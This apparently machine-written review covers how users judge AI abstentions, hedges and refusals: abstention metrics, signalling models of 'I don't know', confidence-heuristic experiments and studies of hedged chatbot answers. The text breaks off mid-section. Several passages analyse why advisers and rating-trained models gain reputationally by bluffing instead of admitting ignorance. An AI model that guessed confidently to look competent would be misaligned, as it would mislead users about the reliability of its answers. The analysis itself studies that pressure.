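# How users interpret AI abstentions: competence, incompetence and the pressure to guess

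## What counts as an AI abstention, and how are users' reactions measured?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of text and use them to compose replies. No model has every fact that users ask for, but a model that lacks one can still produce a fluent answer. Researchers use the term hallucination for a plausible but false answer given as if it were true. The alternative is an abstention, a reply that withholds an answer for whatever reason.

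When an AI abstains, the user avoids a possible error but also misses a possible answer. Some users may read "I don't know" as a sign of care, others as a sign that the system is not very good. This difference matters to the companies that build chatbots, because they train and judge their systems partly by users' reactions. Researchers in several fields have run experiments on how users interpret abstentions, but they use different terms and measures, so two papers on "refusals" can have very little in common.

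### Five replies to one question

Suppose that a user asks, "What is Maria Keller's phone number?" The system could reply in at least five ways.

| Kind of reply | Example | What the user can take from it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | "It is 555-0142." | A number, and no sign that it might be wrong |
| Hedge | "I'm not sure, but I think it is 555-0142." | A number, and a reason to check it |
| Bare knowledge abstention | "I don't know." | No number, and no clue why |
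| Knowledge abstention with a reason | "I can't answer that, as I found conflicting information." | No number, but a hint that several are in circulation |
| Policy refusal | "I can't give out private phone numbers." | No number, and nothing about whether the system has it |

In a knowledge abstention, the system doesn't answer because it lacks the knowledge or evidence, while in a policy refusal it doesn't answer because a rule about safety, ethics or law forbids an answer, whether or not it could give one. A hedge is not an abstention under these definitions because it still gives the user an answer.

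The phone-number question follows an example from Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. They built 213 sets of four closely matched questions. Each set has one question about something fictional or otherwise unknowable, one about something real but sensitive, and two near-copies that a model ought to answer. They then measured how internal activity shifted between a declined question and its answerable twin in six small models. The shifts for missing knowledge and for safety pointed in much the same direction, with a peak similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 on a scale where 1 means identical. The differences between them emerged mainly in the later layers. The two kinds of abstention are therefore similar inside the model, and a user who reads only "I can't help with that" can't tell which kind it is.

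Many papers call every abstention a "refusal", whether the model cannot answer or should not. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for replies that cite insufficient or conflicting information, or that give no reason. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for replies that turn down harmful requests, and sorts them by whether they give no reason or cite a lack of capacity, the system's own rules or the wrongness of the request. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) applies it to both "cannot" and "should not" replies, then divides them into 16 categories. A finding that users dislike refusals may therefore concern facts the system could not find or requests for help with fraud.

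Hedges are also classified inconsistently. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines abstention as refusal to answer but counts expressions of uncertainty as a form of it. The instructions for the automatic judge in *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether models decline unanswerable questions, list "I am not sure" as an example of abstention. Li and colleagues use "hedge" to mean a phrase that softens a refusal. The distinction matters for experiments because a researcher can observe whether users follow a hedged answer, whereas an abstention gives them no answer to follow.

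### What users like, what they infer and what they do

Satisfaction is the easiest outcome to measure. Nahar and colleagues showed 599 people in the United States 18 questions with AI replies and asked after each one, "How satisfied are you with the AI's answer?", on a scale from 1 to 5. Other studies ask people which of two replies they prefer. These ratings measure what users like, and users tend to rate abstentions low.

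Perceived competence is how able the user thinks the system is. Researchers usually measure it with rating scales, asking how well words such as "competent" and "intelligent" describe the system. Trust is broader. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes it as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help its users when the outcome is uncertain. A person could find a system able but untrustworthy, or friendly but incompetent, but ratings may not separate these judgments. Nahar and colleagues asked 13 questions about warmth, competence, trust, usefulness and the intention to use the system again. They then ran a factor analysis, which estimates how many distinct attitudes a set of questions measures, and found only one. The average of the 13 items is a sound measure of overall opinion, but researchers cannot tell from a low score whether users thought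 the system incompetent or merely found it unpleasant.

Reliance is how far a user acts on the system's output. To measure it, most experiments have participants answer a question alone, see the system's advice, and then give a final answer. Researchers can count how often the final answer agrees with the advice, or how often participants change their answer. Neither count reflects whether the advice was good.

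Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and not when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure it and found competing methods. The older one is based only on the user's final decision, so accepting wrong advice counts as over-reliance and rejecting right advice counts as under-reliance. This gives credit to users who were right all along and never weighed the advice. A newer method therefore uses only cases where either the participant's first answer or the system's advice was right, but not both. If the participant's first answer was wrong and the advice right in 40 cases, and the participant switched in 30 of them, the score for relying on the AI is 75%. A second score measures how often the participant keeps a correct first answer when the advice is wrong.

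Both methods are poorly suited to abstentions. Raees and Papangelis lay out eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer, and in every one the system gives advice, right or wrong. To learn whether an abstention helped, a researcher has to compare the user's final decision with the decisions of people who received an answer, or record whether the user looked the matter up. This is harder than adding a rating scale, which may partly explain why so much of the evidence on abstention consists of ratings. The participants in these experiments are also seldom the people a mistake would harm. Of the 22 studies in the review, 20 used lay participants or crowd workers.

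The outcomes can diverge. Raees and Papangelis note that a person may trust a system highly because it agrees with them, or distrust a system and still have to use it. Outcomes have also diverged in experiments on other chatbot features. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites controlled studies in which explanations increased reliance without improving joint decisions, and others in which citations increased trust although they supported the answer only weakly. *Is That Clear?* (2026) reports that users whose chatbot asked clarifying questions could feel better understood and become more willing to accept its answer, even when the answer had unresolved problems. Conversely, an abstention could annoy a user who ends up with the right phone number because the system did not supply a wrong one.

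### One reply or the whole system

Users can judge a single reply or the system that produced it, and the two judgments may differ. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, participants rated each of the 18 replies as they received it and gave their opinion of the system only at the end. Each participant saw zero, two or four abstentions.

An abstention is at a disadvantage in a response-level rating, which covers a single reply, because the user did not get what they wanted. But if a system declines when it is unsure, its other answers deserve more confidence, and that would show up in the ratings of those answers or in a system-level evaluation, which covers the system as a whole. Nahar and colleagues therefore also asked how accurate the actual answers seemed, and compared systems that sometimes abstained with one that never did. Abstentions can also do more harm at the system level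 than single ratings suggest, since a user might forgive each "I don't know" but give up on the product after the tenth. A record of who stops using the system might reveal this, while a vote between two replies would not.

### Coverage, selective accuracy and calibration

Whether users judge a system fairly depends on how well it performs, and measuring the performance of a system that can abstain takes more than one number. For example, suppose two imaginary systems receive the same 100 questions.

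| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 70 | 65 |
| Wrong answers | 30 | 10 |
| Abstentions | 0 | 25 |
| Accuracy (right answers out of all questions) | 70% | 65% |
| Coverage (share of questions answered) | 100% | 75% |
| Selective accuracy (right answers out of those given) | 70% | about 87% |

A has the higher accuracy and B the higher selective accuracy. Suppose that B is A with a rule for when to decline. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes the usual design, in which the system computes an uncertainty score for each question and answers only if the score is below a threshold. On the 25 questions that B declines, A must then get 5 right and 20 wrong. Declining them loses 5 right answers but avoids 20 wrong ones, which is better overall whenever a wrong answer does more than a quarter as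 much harm as a right answer does good.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives a general formula for a system's utility: coverage × (selective accuracy − τ), where τ is the chance of being right at which answering is exactly as good as abstaining. A's utility is 0.70 − τ and B's is 0.65 − 0.75τ, so B scores higher whenever τ is above 0.2. At τ = 0.5, where a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, A scores 0.20 and B 0.275. The net score that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced in *AA-Omniscience* gives errors this same weight. It subtracts wrong answers from right ones and counts an abstention as zero, which gives A 40 points and B 55.

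Real systems divide along similar lines. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a version of this benchmark, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which it launched in October 2026. Models must answer 3,000 open questions without tools, according to the company's methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, with a net score of 46, which means that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54. Its published figures imply that it answered only about 59% of the questions correctly, but only about 5% wrongly.

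Accuracy can hide the difference between abstaining and hallucinating. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about people, places and other entities, two older and smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each described 38.8% of the entities correctly. Llama hallucinated on 30% and Gemma on 59%, and nearly all of that gap consists of questions on which Llama abstained. But a high abstention rate isn't good in itself, since a system that declines every question makes no errors and is useless. Some newer models in the same test declined about half of the questions.

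Calibration, the match between expressed confidence and how often the answers are right, matters more for hedges than for abstentions. If A marked all of its 100 answers "90% sure", it would be overconfident, since only 70 are right. If it marked them all "70% sure", it would be perfectly calibrated over the set, but its user still couldn't tell which 30 to distrust. A system can decline the right questions only if its confidence is lower for wrong answers than for right ones, which calibration alone does not ensure.

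A user who cannot check the answers gets 100 fluent replies from A, and 75 fluent replies and 25 blanks from B, so this user sees the blanks but not the errors. Someone who counts answers would naturally think A more able, and benchmarks that count only correct answers also rank A first. But a user might reason that B is screening its answers because it sometimes declines, and give more weight to the 75 it does provide. Before running their experiment, Nahar and colleagues considered both interpretations. They thought the frequency of abstentions might matter, since an occasional one could suggest prudence and repeated ones a lack of ability.

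### How ratings become training

The user's impression can also shape later models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Usually, people compare replies to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, then adjust the language model so that its replies score highly. The reward model learns what raters preferred, so it favours true answers only as far as raters could recognise them. The method itself does not favour answering over abstaining. Wen and colleagues describe one training scheme that rewards an abstention more than a wrong answer, and they warn that preference data that lean towards abstention can produce a model that declines too often.

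## When is "I don't know" a sign of competence, and when of incompetence?

"I don't know" can come from someone who lacks ordinary knowledge or from someone able enough to see that nobody could answer. A rater who sees an AI abstain has to work out which it is, as does a patient whose doctor admits to being stumped. Economists call this a signalling problem, in which one party knows how competent he is and the other has to infer it from what he chooses to say. The problem predates chatbots, so the theory and many of the experiments concern human advisers.

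### A worked example

Suppose that half of all advisers are competent and half are weak, and that 40% of the questions people bring them are unanswerable, meaning nobody could know the answer at the time. Competent advisers know the answer to every answerable question, and weak advisers know the answer to 40% of the answerable ones. If each kind of adviser gets 500 questions, the counts are as follows.

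| | Unanswerable | Answerable, and the adviser knows | Answerable, but the adviser doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent advisers | 200 | 300 | 0 |
| Weak advisers | 200 | 120 | 180 |

If everyone is honest, competent advisers say "I don't know" 200 times and weak ones 380 times. A listener who hears it should lower the chance that the adviser is competent from 50% to about 34% (200 in 580). A listener who hears an answer should raise it to about 71% (300 in 420). So among honest advisers, saying "I don't know" is some evidence of incompetence, even though every competent adviser says it on two questions out of five.

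An honest "I don't know" lowers a listener's confidence in an established expert less than in a stranger, because the effect depends on what the listener believed before. The admission multiplies the odds that the adviser is competent by 200/380, or about 0.53. A listener who starts out 50% sure that the adviser is competent ends at 34%, while one who starts at 90% ends at 83%.

The inference also depends on what the listener knows about the question. If the listener knows that it is unanswerable, both strong and weak advisers would say "I don't know", so the probability that the adviser is strong stays at 50%. If the listener knows that the question has a findable answer, only weak advisers would say it, so the probability drops to zero.

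Now suppose that weak advisers bluff on 80% of the questions they don't know the answer to. They then say "I don't know" only 76 times, while the competent advisers, who are still honest, say it 200 times. An adviser who says "I don't know" now has a 200 in 276 chance of being competent, about 72%. Giving an answer is now the bad sign, because only 300 of the 724 answers, about 41%, come from competent advisers.

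Between these cases lies a rate of bluffing at which the phrase means nothing. If weak advisers bluff on a share *b* of what they don't know, they say "I don't know" 380 × (1 − *b*) times, and the probability of competence after an admission is

200 / (200 + 380 × (1 − *b*)).

This equals 50% when 380 × (1 − *b*) = 200, so *b* = 180/380, or about 47%. An admission suggests weakness if weak advisers bluff less often than that, and competence if they bluff more often. The break-even rate rises if competent advisers bluff as well. If competent advisers bluff on half of the questions they can't answer, it rises to about 74%.

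The rate of bluffing is unlikely to stay constant if advisers care about their reputation and listeners know roughly what the rate is. Above 47%, weak advisers look better if they admit ignorance, so some would stop bluffing. Below 47%, bluffing looks better and more would start. The rate therefore tends towards 47%, where "I don't know" carries no information about competence. For the phrase to remain a sign of competence, weak advisers need another reason to keep bluffing. For example, they might not realise that they don't know, or they might earn money for each answer.

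### Why good experts also avoid admitting ignorance

The example assumes that competent advisers tell the truth even when it hurts their reputation. *I Don't Know* (Backus and Little, 2020) drops that assumption and models a political decision-maker who consults an expert on a policy whose effects may be impossible to know.

In Backus and Little's basic model, the truth has two possible values. The expert is either good or bad, and the question is either answerable or not. A good expert learns the truth whenever the question is answerable, and a bad expert never does. Experts know which kind they are. The decision-maker doesn't, but knows how common each kind of expert and question is and draws the correct inference from what the expert says. In the simplest version, experts care only about how competent they seem afterwards. The model also assumes that experts with the same information about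 their prospects behave in the same way, so a good expert isn't honest merely because he is good.

The result depends heavily on this last assumption. A good expert faced with an unanswerable question has no answer, just like a bad expert, and admitting this puts him in the same group as the bad expert. If he guesses, he may be taken for one of the people who knew. Both kinds of expert are therefore tempted to guess.

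Backus and Little find that the temptation to guess often remains even if the decision-maker can later check whether the answer was right, and that a check on whether the question was answerable works better. The worked example shows why. Suppose its questions are yes-or-no, so that a guess is right half of the time, and the listener at first expects everyone to be honest. Anyone who gives a wrong answer, or who answers an unanswerable question, must then seem weak. The table gives the average probability of competence that an adviser without an answer can expect the listener to assign them.

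| What the listener checks | Competent adviser who admits ignorance | Competent adviser who guesses | Weak adviser who admits ignorance | Weak adviser who guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34% | 71% | 34% | 71% |
| Whether the answer was right | 34% | 36% | 34% | 36% |
| Whether the question was answerable | 50% | 0% | 26% | 34% |
| Both | 50% | 0% | 26% | 17% |

When the listener checks only the answer, they put the chance that an adviser is competent at 71% after a right guess and zero after a wrong one, an average of 36%. An admission gets 34%. That small advantage for guessing is enough to make honesty collapse altogether. Once competent advisers guess as readily as weak ones, a wrong answer shows only that the adviser didn't know, so the listener puts the chance of competence at 34%, the same as after an admission. A right answer raises it to 56%. Guessing can then only help,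 so no adviser has a reason to say "I don't know".

Checking whether a question was answerable separates the two kinds of adviser because only the competent one can tell in advance. When he has no answer, he knows the question is unanswerable and expects the check to confirm it. Admitting ignorance then leaves his reputation at 50%, while any answer, even a correct one, would expose him as a bluffer. The weak adviser can't tell whether a question is unanswerable or just beyond him. Of the 380 questions he can't answer, 200 are unanswerable and 180 are beyond him. If he admits ignorance, his reputation stays at 50% in the first case and falls to zero in the second, for an average of 26%. Bluffing gives him 34%, so weak advisers still bluff, but listeners learn to discount their answers, and with these numbers the bluffing settles at about 27% of what they don't know. If the listener also checks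 the answer, bluffing gives only 17%, and both kinds of adviser do better by admitting ignorance.

Checking whether a forecast was possible also has a practical advantage, because another expert may be able to do it without waiting years for the outcome.

These results depend on the numbers, and checking the answer is sometimes enough to keep experts honest. In the example, an expert who doesn't know the answer will still admit it if a guess would be right less than about 48% of the time. A yes-or-no guess is right more often than that, but a guess at somebody's phone number almost never is. Advisers can also stay honest if their reputation is high to begin with. If 90% of them are competent, the listener puts the chance that an adviser is competent at 83% after an honest admission, but at only 48% on average after a coin-flip guess. Experts who care whether the policy works, and not only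 how they look, have a further reason to admit they don't know.

Backus and Little's supplement to the paper covers experts who care about policy, other assumptions about what good and bad experts know, and degrees of competence and difficulty. The model still assumes a listener who knows the base rates and calculates from them. Real listeners may not know how often weak advisers bluff, and probably few of them calculate anything. Experiments are needed to test whether they behave as if they did.

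### The confidence heuristic

Most of the experiments vary how confident an adviser sounds, and few include an adviser who gives no answer. They are still relevant to "I don't know" because in both cases people have to judge whether someone who admits doubt knows less.

*Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) reports three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers who had estimated the chance that each of a series of stocks would rise. The moderate adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the extreme adviser was overconfident. In all three experiments the students tended to prefer the extreme adviser. Two thirds of them would rather hire him, according to a Wake Forest University press release on the research, *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001).

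Both advisers predicted the same direction for each of 24 stocks, and both were right on 18. The extreme adviser differed only in expressing 15 percentage points more confidence, saying 80%, for instance, where the moderate one said 65%. Yet his confidence affected how knowledgeable the students thought he was and, in the third experiment, how many correct predictions they thought he had made. Price and Stone concluded that people use a "confidence heuristic", assuming that the more confident adviser knows more and is right more often.

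In the third experiment, students who scored higher on need for cognition, a measure of how much a person enjoys thinking, were if anything more inclined to prefer the extreme adviser. This result gives little support to the idea that mental laziness explains the preference.

The preference for the extreme adviser may also be more reasonable than it looks. Suppose the moderate adviser says 75% every time, which is perfectly calibrated for someone who is right on 18 of 24 stocks, and the extreme adviser says 90%. On each of the 18 successes, the extreme adviser misses by 10 points and the moderate adviser by 25. On each of the six failures, the extreme adviser misses by 90 points and the moderate adviser by 75. Averaged over all 24 stocks, the extreme adviser misses by 30 points and the moderate adviser by 37.5. Forecasting researchers usually square the errors so that big misses count for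 more, and the moderate adviser wins on that measure. But a student who noted who came closer each time would have found the overconfident adviser better without needing a heuristic.

Price and Stone considered a version of this objection, noting that the students might have liked the extreme adviser because his forecasts were easier to tell apart. Their experiments show that people can prefer overconfidence even when they see the results, but they are weaker evidence that people ignore accuracy, because the two advisers were always equally accurate.

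### What happens when the error comes out

A single mistake can be much more conspicuous in a courtroom than six failed forecasts out of 24. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) found that such a mistake can make a confident witness less credible than an uncertain one. *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007) describes the first experiment, in which 48 students each read one of four versions of a trial transcript. The key witness was either absolutely sure or openly uncertain, and in half of the versions wrongly claimed that a campus thief had left the victim's room an hour and a half earlier than the victim said.

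Readers found the confident witness more credible than the uncertain one when neither made an error, but less credible when both did. An uncertain prosecution witness who made an error was as likely to lead to a guilty verdict as a confident one who made none.

In the second experiment, 103 participants judged two witnesses who contradicted each other about a car accident. The participants at first believed the confident witness. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day, they found the unconfident one more credible. This design is stronger than the first experiment's because the same people changed their minds once they knew of the errors. The first experiment also had only about a dozen readers for each version.

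*The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)* (Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun, 2008) argues that confidence works at first because people presume that others are well calibrated until there is evidence to the contrary. A confident speaker loses this benefit of the doubt when their confidence turns out not to match their accuracy. In two further experiments with opposing witnesses, neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom participants believed. The ability to compare the two seems to develop with age. In the four experiments of *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, children of five and six judged informants by their confidence and by their accuracy, but only adults took account of whether the two matched.

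Price and Stone's participants also saw errors, but still preferred the overconfident adviser. Sah, Moore and MacCoun tried to explain the conflict in *Cheap talk and credibility* (2013) by varying accuracy, confidence and what the listener could find out.

In one experiment, 184 people, nearly all students, estimated the weights of strangers from photographs of the head and shoulders. After a first estimate, each participant received advice from a fictional adviser who, they were told, had seen the whole body. Better estimates earned more tickets in a lottery for $100 prizes. The confident adviser was on average 95% sure of the advice and the unconfident one 30% sure. For the first five photographs, half of the participants had an adviser who was always right and half had one who was always wrong, and all of them learned the true weight each time. They then saw five more photographs without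 confidence ratings or feedback, and rated the adviser at the end.

A second study, with 377 people, used only five photographs. One group got free feedback on the adviser's accuracy, another got none, and a third could buy it. The credibility ratings below, on a scale from 1 to 5, come from the group that got free feedback.

| Adviser | First study | Second study, free feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 4.00 | 4.41 |
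| Unconfident and right | 3.67 | 4.27 |
| Unconfident and wrong | 2.84 | 2.98 |
| Confident and wrong | 2.23 | 2.39 |

Accuracy mattered most. Confidence hurt an inaccurate adviser in both studies. It helped an accurate adviser a little in the first study, but in the second the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

In the first study, confidence raised an accurate adviser's rating by 0.33 points and lowered an inaccurate adviser's by 0.61. An adviser who wants good ratings should therefore sound confident only if the chance of being right is above about 65%. Using the second study's figures, the threshold is about 81%. These advisers were right or wrong five times in a row, so the thresholds don't carry over directly to a single answer, but they show that bluffing can lower an adviser's expected rating when feedback is free.

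Without feedback there is no such threshold. Participants rated the confident adviser at 3.54 and the unconfident one at 3.20, and could not tell who was accurate. Sah and colleagues also measured how far each participant moved towards the advice, where 0 means not at all and 1 means all the way. Participants moved by 0.93 for the confident adviser and 0.60 for the unconfident one. Confidence affected whose advice they followed more than the ratings alone would suggest, because they were cautious about praising an adviser they couldn't check.

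The group that could buy feedback resembles most people who take advice, who could check it if they made the effort. Feedback on one photograph cost one lottery ticket, half the reward for a perfect estimate. About 44% of participants bought it at least once. They checked the wrong adviser more often, with 53% of those who had an unconfident adviser buying feedback, against 35% of those who had a confident one. Confidence therefore both persuaded people and made them less likely to find out that they shouldn't have been persuaded.

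Among participants who bought no feedback, the confident adviser moved estimates by 0.83 and the unconfident one by 0.42. Among those who bought some, the figures were 0.67 and 0.68. Feedback may have eliminated the confidence heuristic, but because participants chose whether to buy it, the buyers may simply have been more careful people.

Sah and colleagues offer several explanations for why Price and Stone's students kept preferring the overconfident adviser. The students did not have to make predictions and apparently had no money at stake, so they may have paid less attention to the results. The two advisers were also equally accurate and only 15 points apart in confidence, compared with about 65 points in the weight experiments, so the overconfidence may have been too slight to notice. This last explanation is plausible and rather discouraging, because it would mean that advisers can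 exaggerate moderately without being penalized, even when people can see the outcomes.

The pattern fits the signalling example fairly well. People treat confidence as a sign of competence when they can't check it, and revise that judgment when they can. A chatbot user who never checks the replies is most like the group without feedback, but separate experiments are needed to test whether people respond to feedback on an AI in the same way.

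### An unsure adviser and an uncertain forecast

In all of these studies, the unconfident speaker might be admitting either that he personally is in doubt or that the matter itself is uncertain. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) separated these two possibilities. In its 11 studies, 4,806 participants received advice about an uncertain event, such as the result of a sports game, and made a forecast. In most of the studies they then rated the quality of the advice, and in two they chose between advisers.

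Advisers who said they were "not sure" got worse ratings than confident ones, as earlier research would predict. But advisers were rated no lower for giving a range of outcomes, a numerical probability, or a statement that one result was more likely than another. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, a summary of the research, adds that participants rated such advice as highly as certain advice or higher, and that most were inclined to choose the adviser who included the uncertainty. However, participants disliked it when an adviser who otherwise seemed confident added "probably".

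In later experiments by Gaertig and Simmons (2023), people could use either their own forecast or an adviser's. In all but one of the studies, they leaned towards the adviser's forecast more often when it came with a confidence interval, a range that probably contains the true value. The difference was not always statistically significant.

"There is a 70% chance that the home team wins" and "I'm not sure, but I think the home team wins" may describe the same state of mind. But the first attributes the doubt to the game, and putting a number on it takes some knowledge, while the second attributes the doubt to the speaker. In terms of the worked example, the first adviser protects his reputation by telling the listener that part of the question is unanswerable, while the second leaves the listener wondering whether a better adviser would have known.

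Løhre (2020) suggests that people may accept uncertainty more readily when a decision-maker attributes it to chance or outside causes than to their own lack of knowledge. In some studies over-precise forecasts make experts more credible, while in others giving ranges does them no harm. Rude (2023) asks whether these findings could be reconciled by whether people see the uncertainty as knowable or random. People would then expect a precise answer from an expert when they regard the question as knowable, but find such an answer naive when they regard it as random. These explanations are hypotheses, and neither the distinction between knowable and random uncertainty nor the wording in Gaertig and Simmons's studies establishes that people reason this way.

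Gaertig and Simmons's results still seem to conflict with Price and Stone's, in which students liked the moderate stock adviser less than the bolder one, though both gave numerical probabilities. One difference is that the students compared two advisers who both gave percentages, while Gaertig and Simmons compared uncertain forecasts with certain ones. People might accept percentages and still be more impressed by an 80% than by a 65%. The students also saw how the stocks performed, which made the bolder percentages look closer to the truth most of the time.

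Another limit is that the unsure advisers and witnesses in nearly every experiment described so far hedged but still gave an answer, whether a forecast, a weight or an account of the accident. The studies therefore show that the way a person expresses doubt affects how competent he seems, but not how much less competent he seems when he gives no answer.

### Scientists who admit what they don't know

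Research on intellectual humility, the awareness that one's knowledge and beliefs might be limited or wrong, comes closer to studying true admissions of ignorance. Its findings seem at first to contradict the confidence heuristic. *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists* (Koetke, Schumann and colleagues, 2025) found that people trusted humble scientists more.

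The paper reports five studies with a total of 2,034 participants. In the first, 298 people rated scientists in general, and those who thought scientists were humbler also thought they were more trustworthy (a correlation of 0.62). A correlation can't show which came first, and people who already trust scientists may credit them with many virtues, including humility. Liberals, for example, saw more humility in scientists than conservatives did, although the link with trust remained when the researchers controlled for political orientation.

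In the second study, Koetke and colleagues randomly assigned 317 people to read one of three articles about an invented scientist, Dr Susan Moore, who was researching treatments for long COVID. In the humble version, a colleague described her as "not afraid to admit when she doesn't yet know something". In the arrogant version, the colleague said she was "not afraid to assert what she knows". The neutral version had no such cues.

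Readers gave the humble Dr Moore an average trustworthiness score of 6.43, the neutral one 6.17 and the arrogant one 5.62. The gap between humble and neutral was not statistically significant, so most of the effect in this study came from readers trusting the arrogant version less. In the third study, 369 people read about a psychologist who studied conversations across political divides. The humble version scored 6.46, clearly higher than the neutral one at 5.98, and the arrogant one scored 5.33. The researchers found no evidence that the scientist's gender made a difference.

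Koetke and colleagues' trustworthiness scale measures expertise, benevolence (concern for others) and integrity. In the study of Dr Moore, the description accounted for about 19% of the variation in ratings of benevolence and 13% for integrity, but only 6% for expertise. Humility therefore improved ratings of her character more than ratings of her expertise. This partly resolves the conflict with Price and Stone, whose students judged how knowledgeable an adviser was and whom they would hire, not whether he was kind or honest.

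The readers also had good reason to think Dr Moore competent before they learned anything about her humility, because every version of the article presented her as a scientist with new findings. In the worked example, a listener who is 90% sure that an adviser is competent should lose little of that confidence after an honest "I don't know". The stock advisers and the strangers guessing people's weights had no such reputation, so listeners had to infer their competence mostly from how they spoke.

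Dr Moore also did not decline to answer any question the reader had asked. A colleague praised her general willingness to admit ignorance, and the word "yet" suggested that she would go on to find out. Readers could appreciate this evidence of good character without being denied an answer. If she had answered a patient's question about the new treatment with "I don't know", the patient would have had to decide whether any scientist could have answered it. Backus and Little's decision-maker faces the same problem. The colleague's praise would help only if it made the patient more inclined to think that no scientist could.

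## How do hedged answers change users' trust and reliance?

A hedged answer is still an answer, so researchers can show everyone the same answer, add "I'm not sure, but..." for some people, and compare how many in each group accept it. In experiments with chatbots, such hedges usually make people less willing to accept an answer. Whether this helps users depends on whether the hedged answers are the wrong ones and whether users have another way to find the right ones.

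### Medical questions and an unreliable search engine

Later researchers often build on an experiment in *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions that few laypeople could answer from memory. Three groups saw answers from a fictional search engine called "AI system A", and a fourth group worked without it. Everyone could use other sources, such as internet searches.

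The answers came from the July 2023 version of Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. The researchers chose four questions that it had answered correctly and four that it had got wrong. One group saw the answers without hedges. A second group saw the same answers, but half opened with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For a third group, half opened with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers randomised which answers carried a hedge, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one.

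| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 104 | 92 | 94 | 114 |
| Final answers that matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8%* | 77.6% | 58.4%* |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66* | 3.80 | n/a |
| Belief that the system is trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 | n/a |
| Willingness to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91* | 3.36 | n/a |
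| Correct final answers | 63.9% | 72.8%* | 67.9% | 74.2%* |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the group without hedges.

First-person hedges lowered agreement with the system by 6 percentage points and raised accuracy by 9, almost to the level of people who had no AI. Impersonal hedges changed agreement, confidence and accuracy in the same directions as first-person hedges, but the changes were smaller and none was significant.

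Kim and colleagues found no significant difference in agreement, confidence or accuracy between participants who saw first-person hedges ("I'm not sure") and those who saw impersonal ones ("It's not clear"). The groups differed only in how willing they were to use the system. Compared with unhedged answers in the same group, impersonal hedges reduced agreement more, from 84.7% to 70.9%, a significant drop. With first-person hedges, agreement fell from 79.5% to 73.4%, which could be chance.

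The first-person hedges made participants less willing to use the system, and one complained that it was "very non-committal in its answers". Yet participants rated its trustworthiness, which on this scale includes its ability, about as highly as the group without hedges did, and they made better decisions with it. A company that measured only willingness to use the system would have ranked the most helpful version last.

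Random hedges gave no clue about which answers were wrong, but they still improved accuracy because people trusted this system far too much. On the four questions the system got wrong, people who saw its answers without hedges answered correctly only 33.0% of the time, compared with 64.7% for people working alone. Accuracy was 47.8% with first-person hedges and 40.1% with impersonal ones. On the questions the system got right, neither hedged group did worse than the group without hedges. This breakdown was exploratory, meaning that the researchers had not committed to it in advance.

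Random hedges would probably not help users of a more accurate system. In the impersonal group, a hedge raised participants' accuracy on the system's wrong answers by about 15 points, from 32.8% to 48.0%, but lowered their accuracy on its right answers by about 12 points, from 94.8% to 83.1%. With as many wrong answers as right ones, the net effect is a small gain. But if the system were right 90% of the time and people reacted the same way, random hedging would lower their overall accuracy by about 9 points. It would break even if the system were right about 57% of the time. These estimates are rough, and people might react differently to a system they knew to be good, but a mostly reliable system clearly has to hedge selectively.

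Hedges also encouraged some people to look for information elsewhere. In the first-person group, participants reported doing their own internet search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones, a significant difference. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* (Sohn, Hong and Park) found a larger gap in a pilot study of quiz questions. Participants opened the cited source for 70% of hedged answers and 30% of unhedged ones, but the pilot had only six participants, so the result is only illustrative.

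### The model's confidence and the user's

A hedge could do more than make people generally cautious if its wording reflected how likely the answer was to be right. Language models have some information about this because they assign probabilities to the possible answers. The probability of the chosen answer serves as a measure of the model's internal confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared this measure with users' estimates of how likely the model was to be right.

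The participants were 301 native English speakers in the United States, each of whom judged 40 answers. The answers came from three models that are now old. Some participants saw multiple-choice answers from GPT-3.5 or PaLM2, and others saw short trivia answers from a version of GPT-4o.

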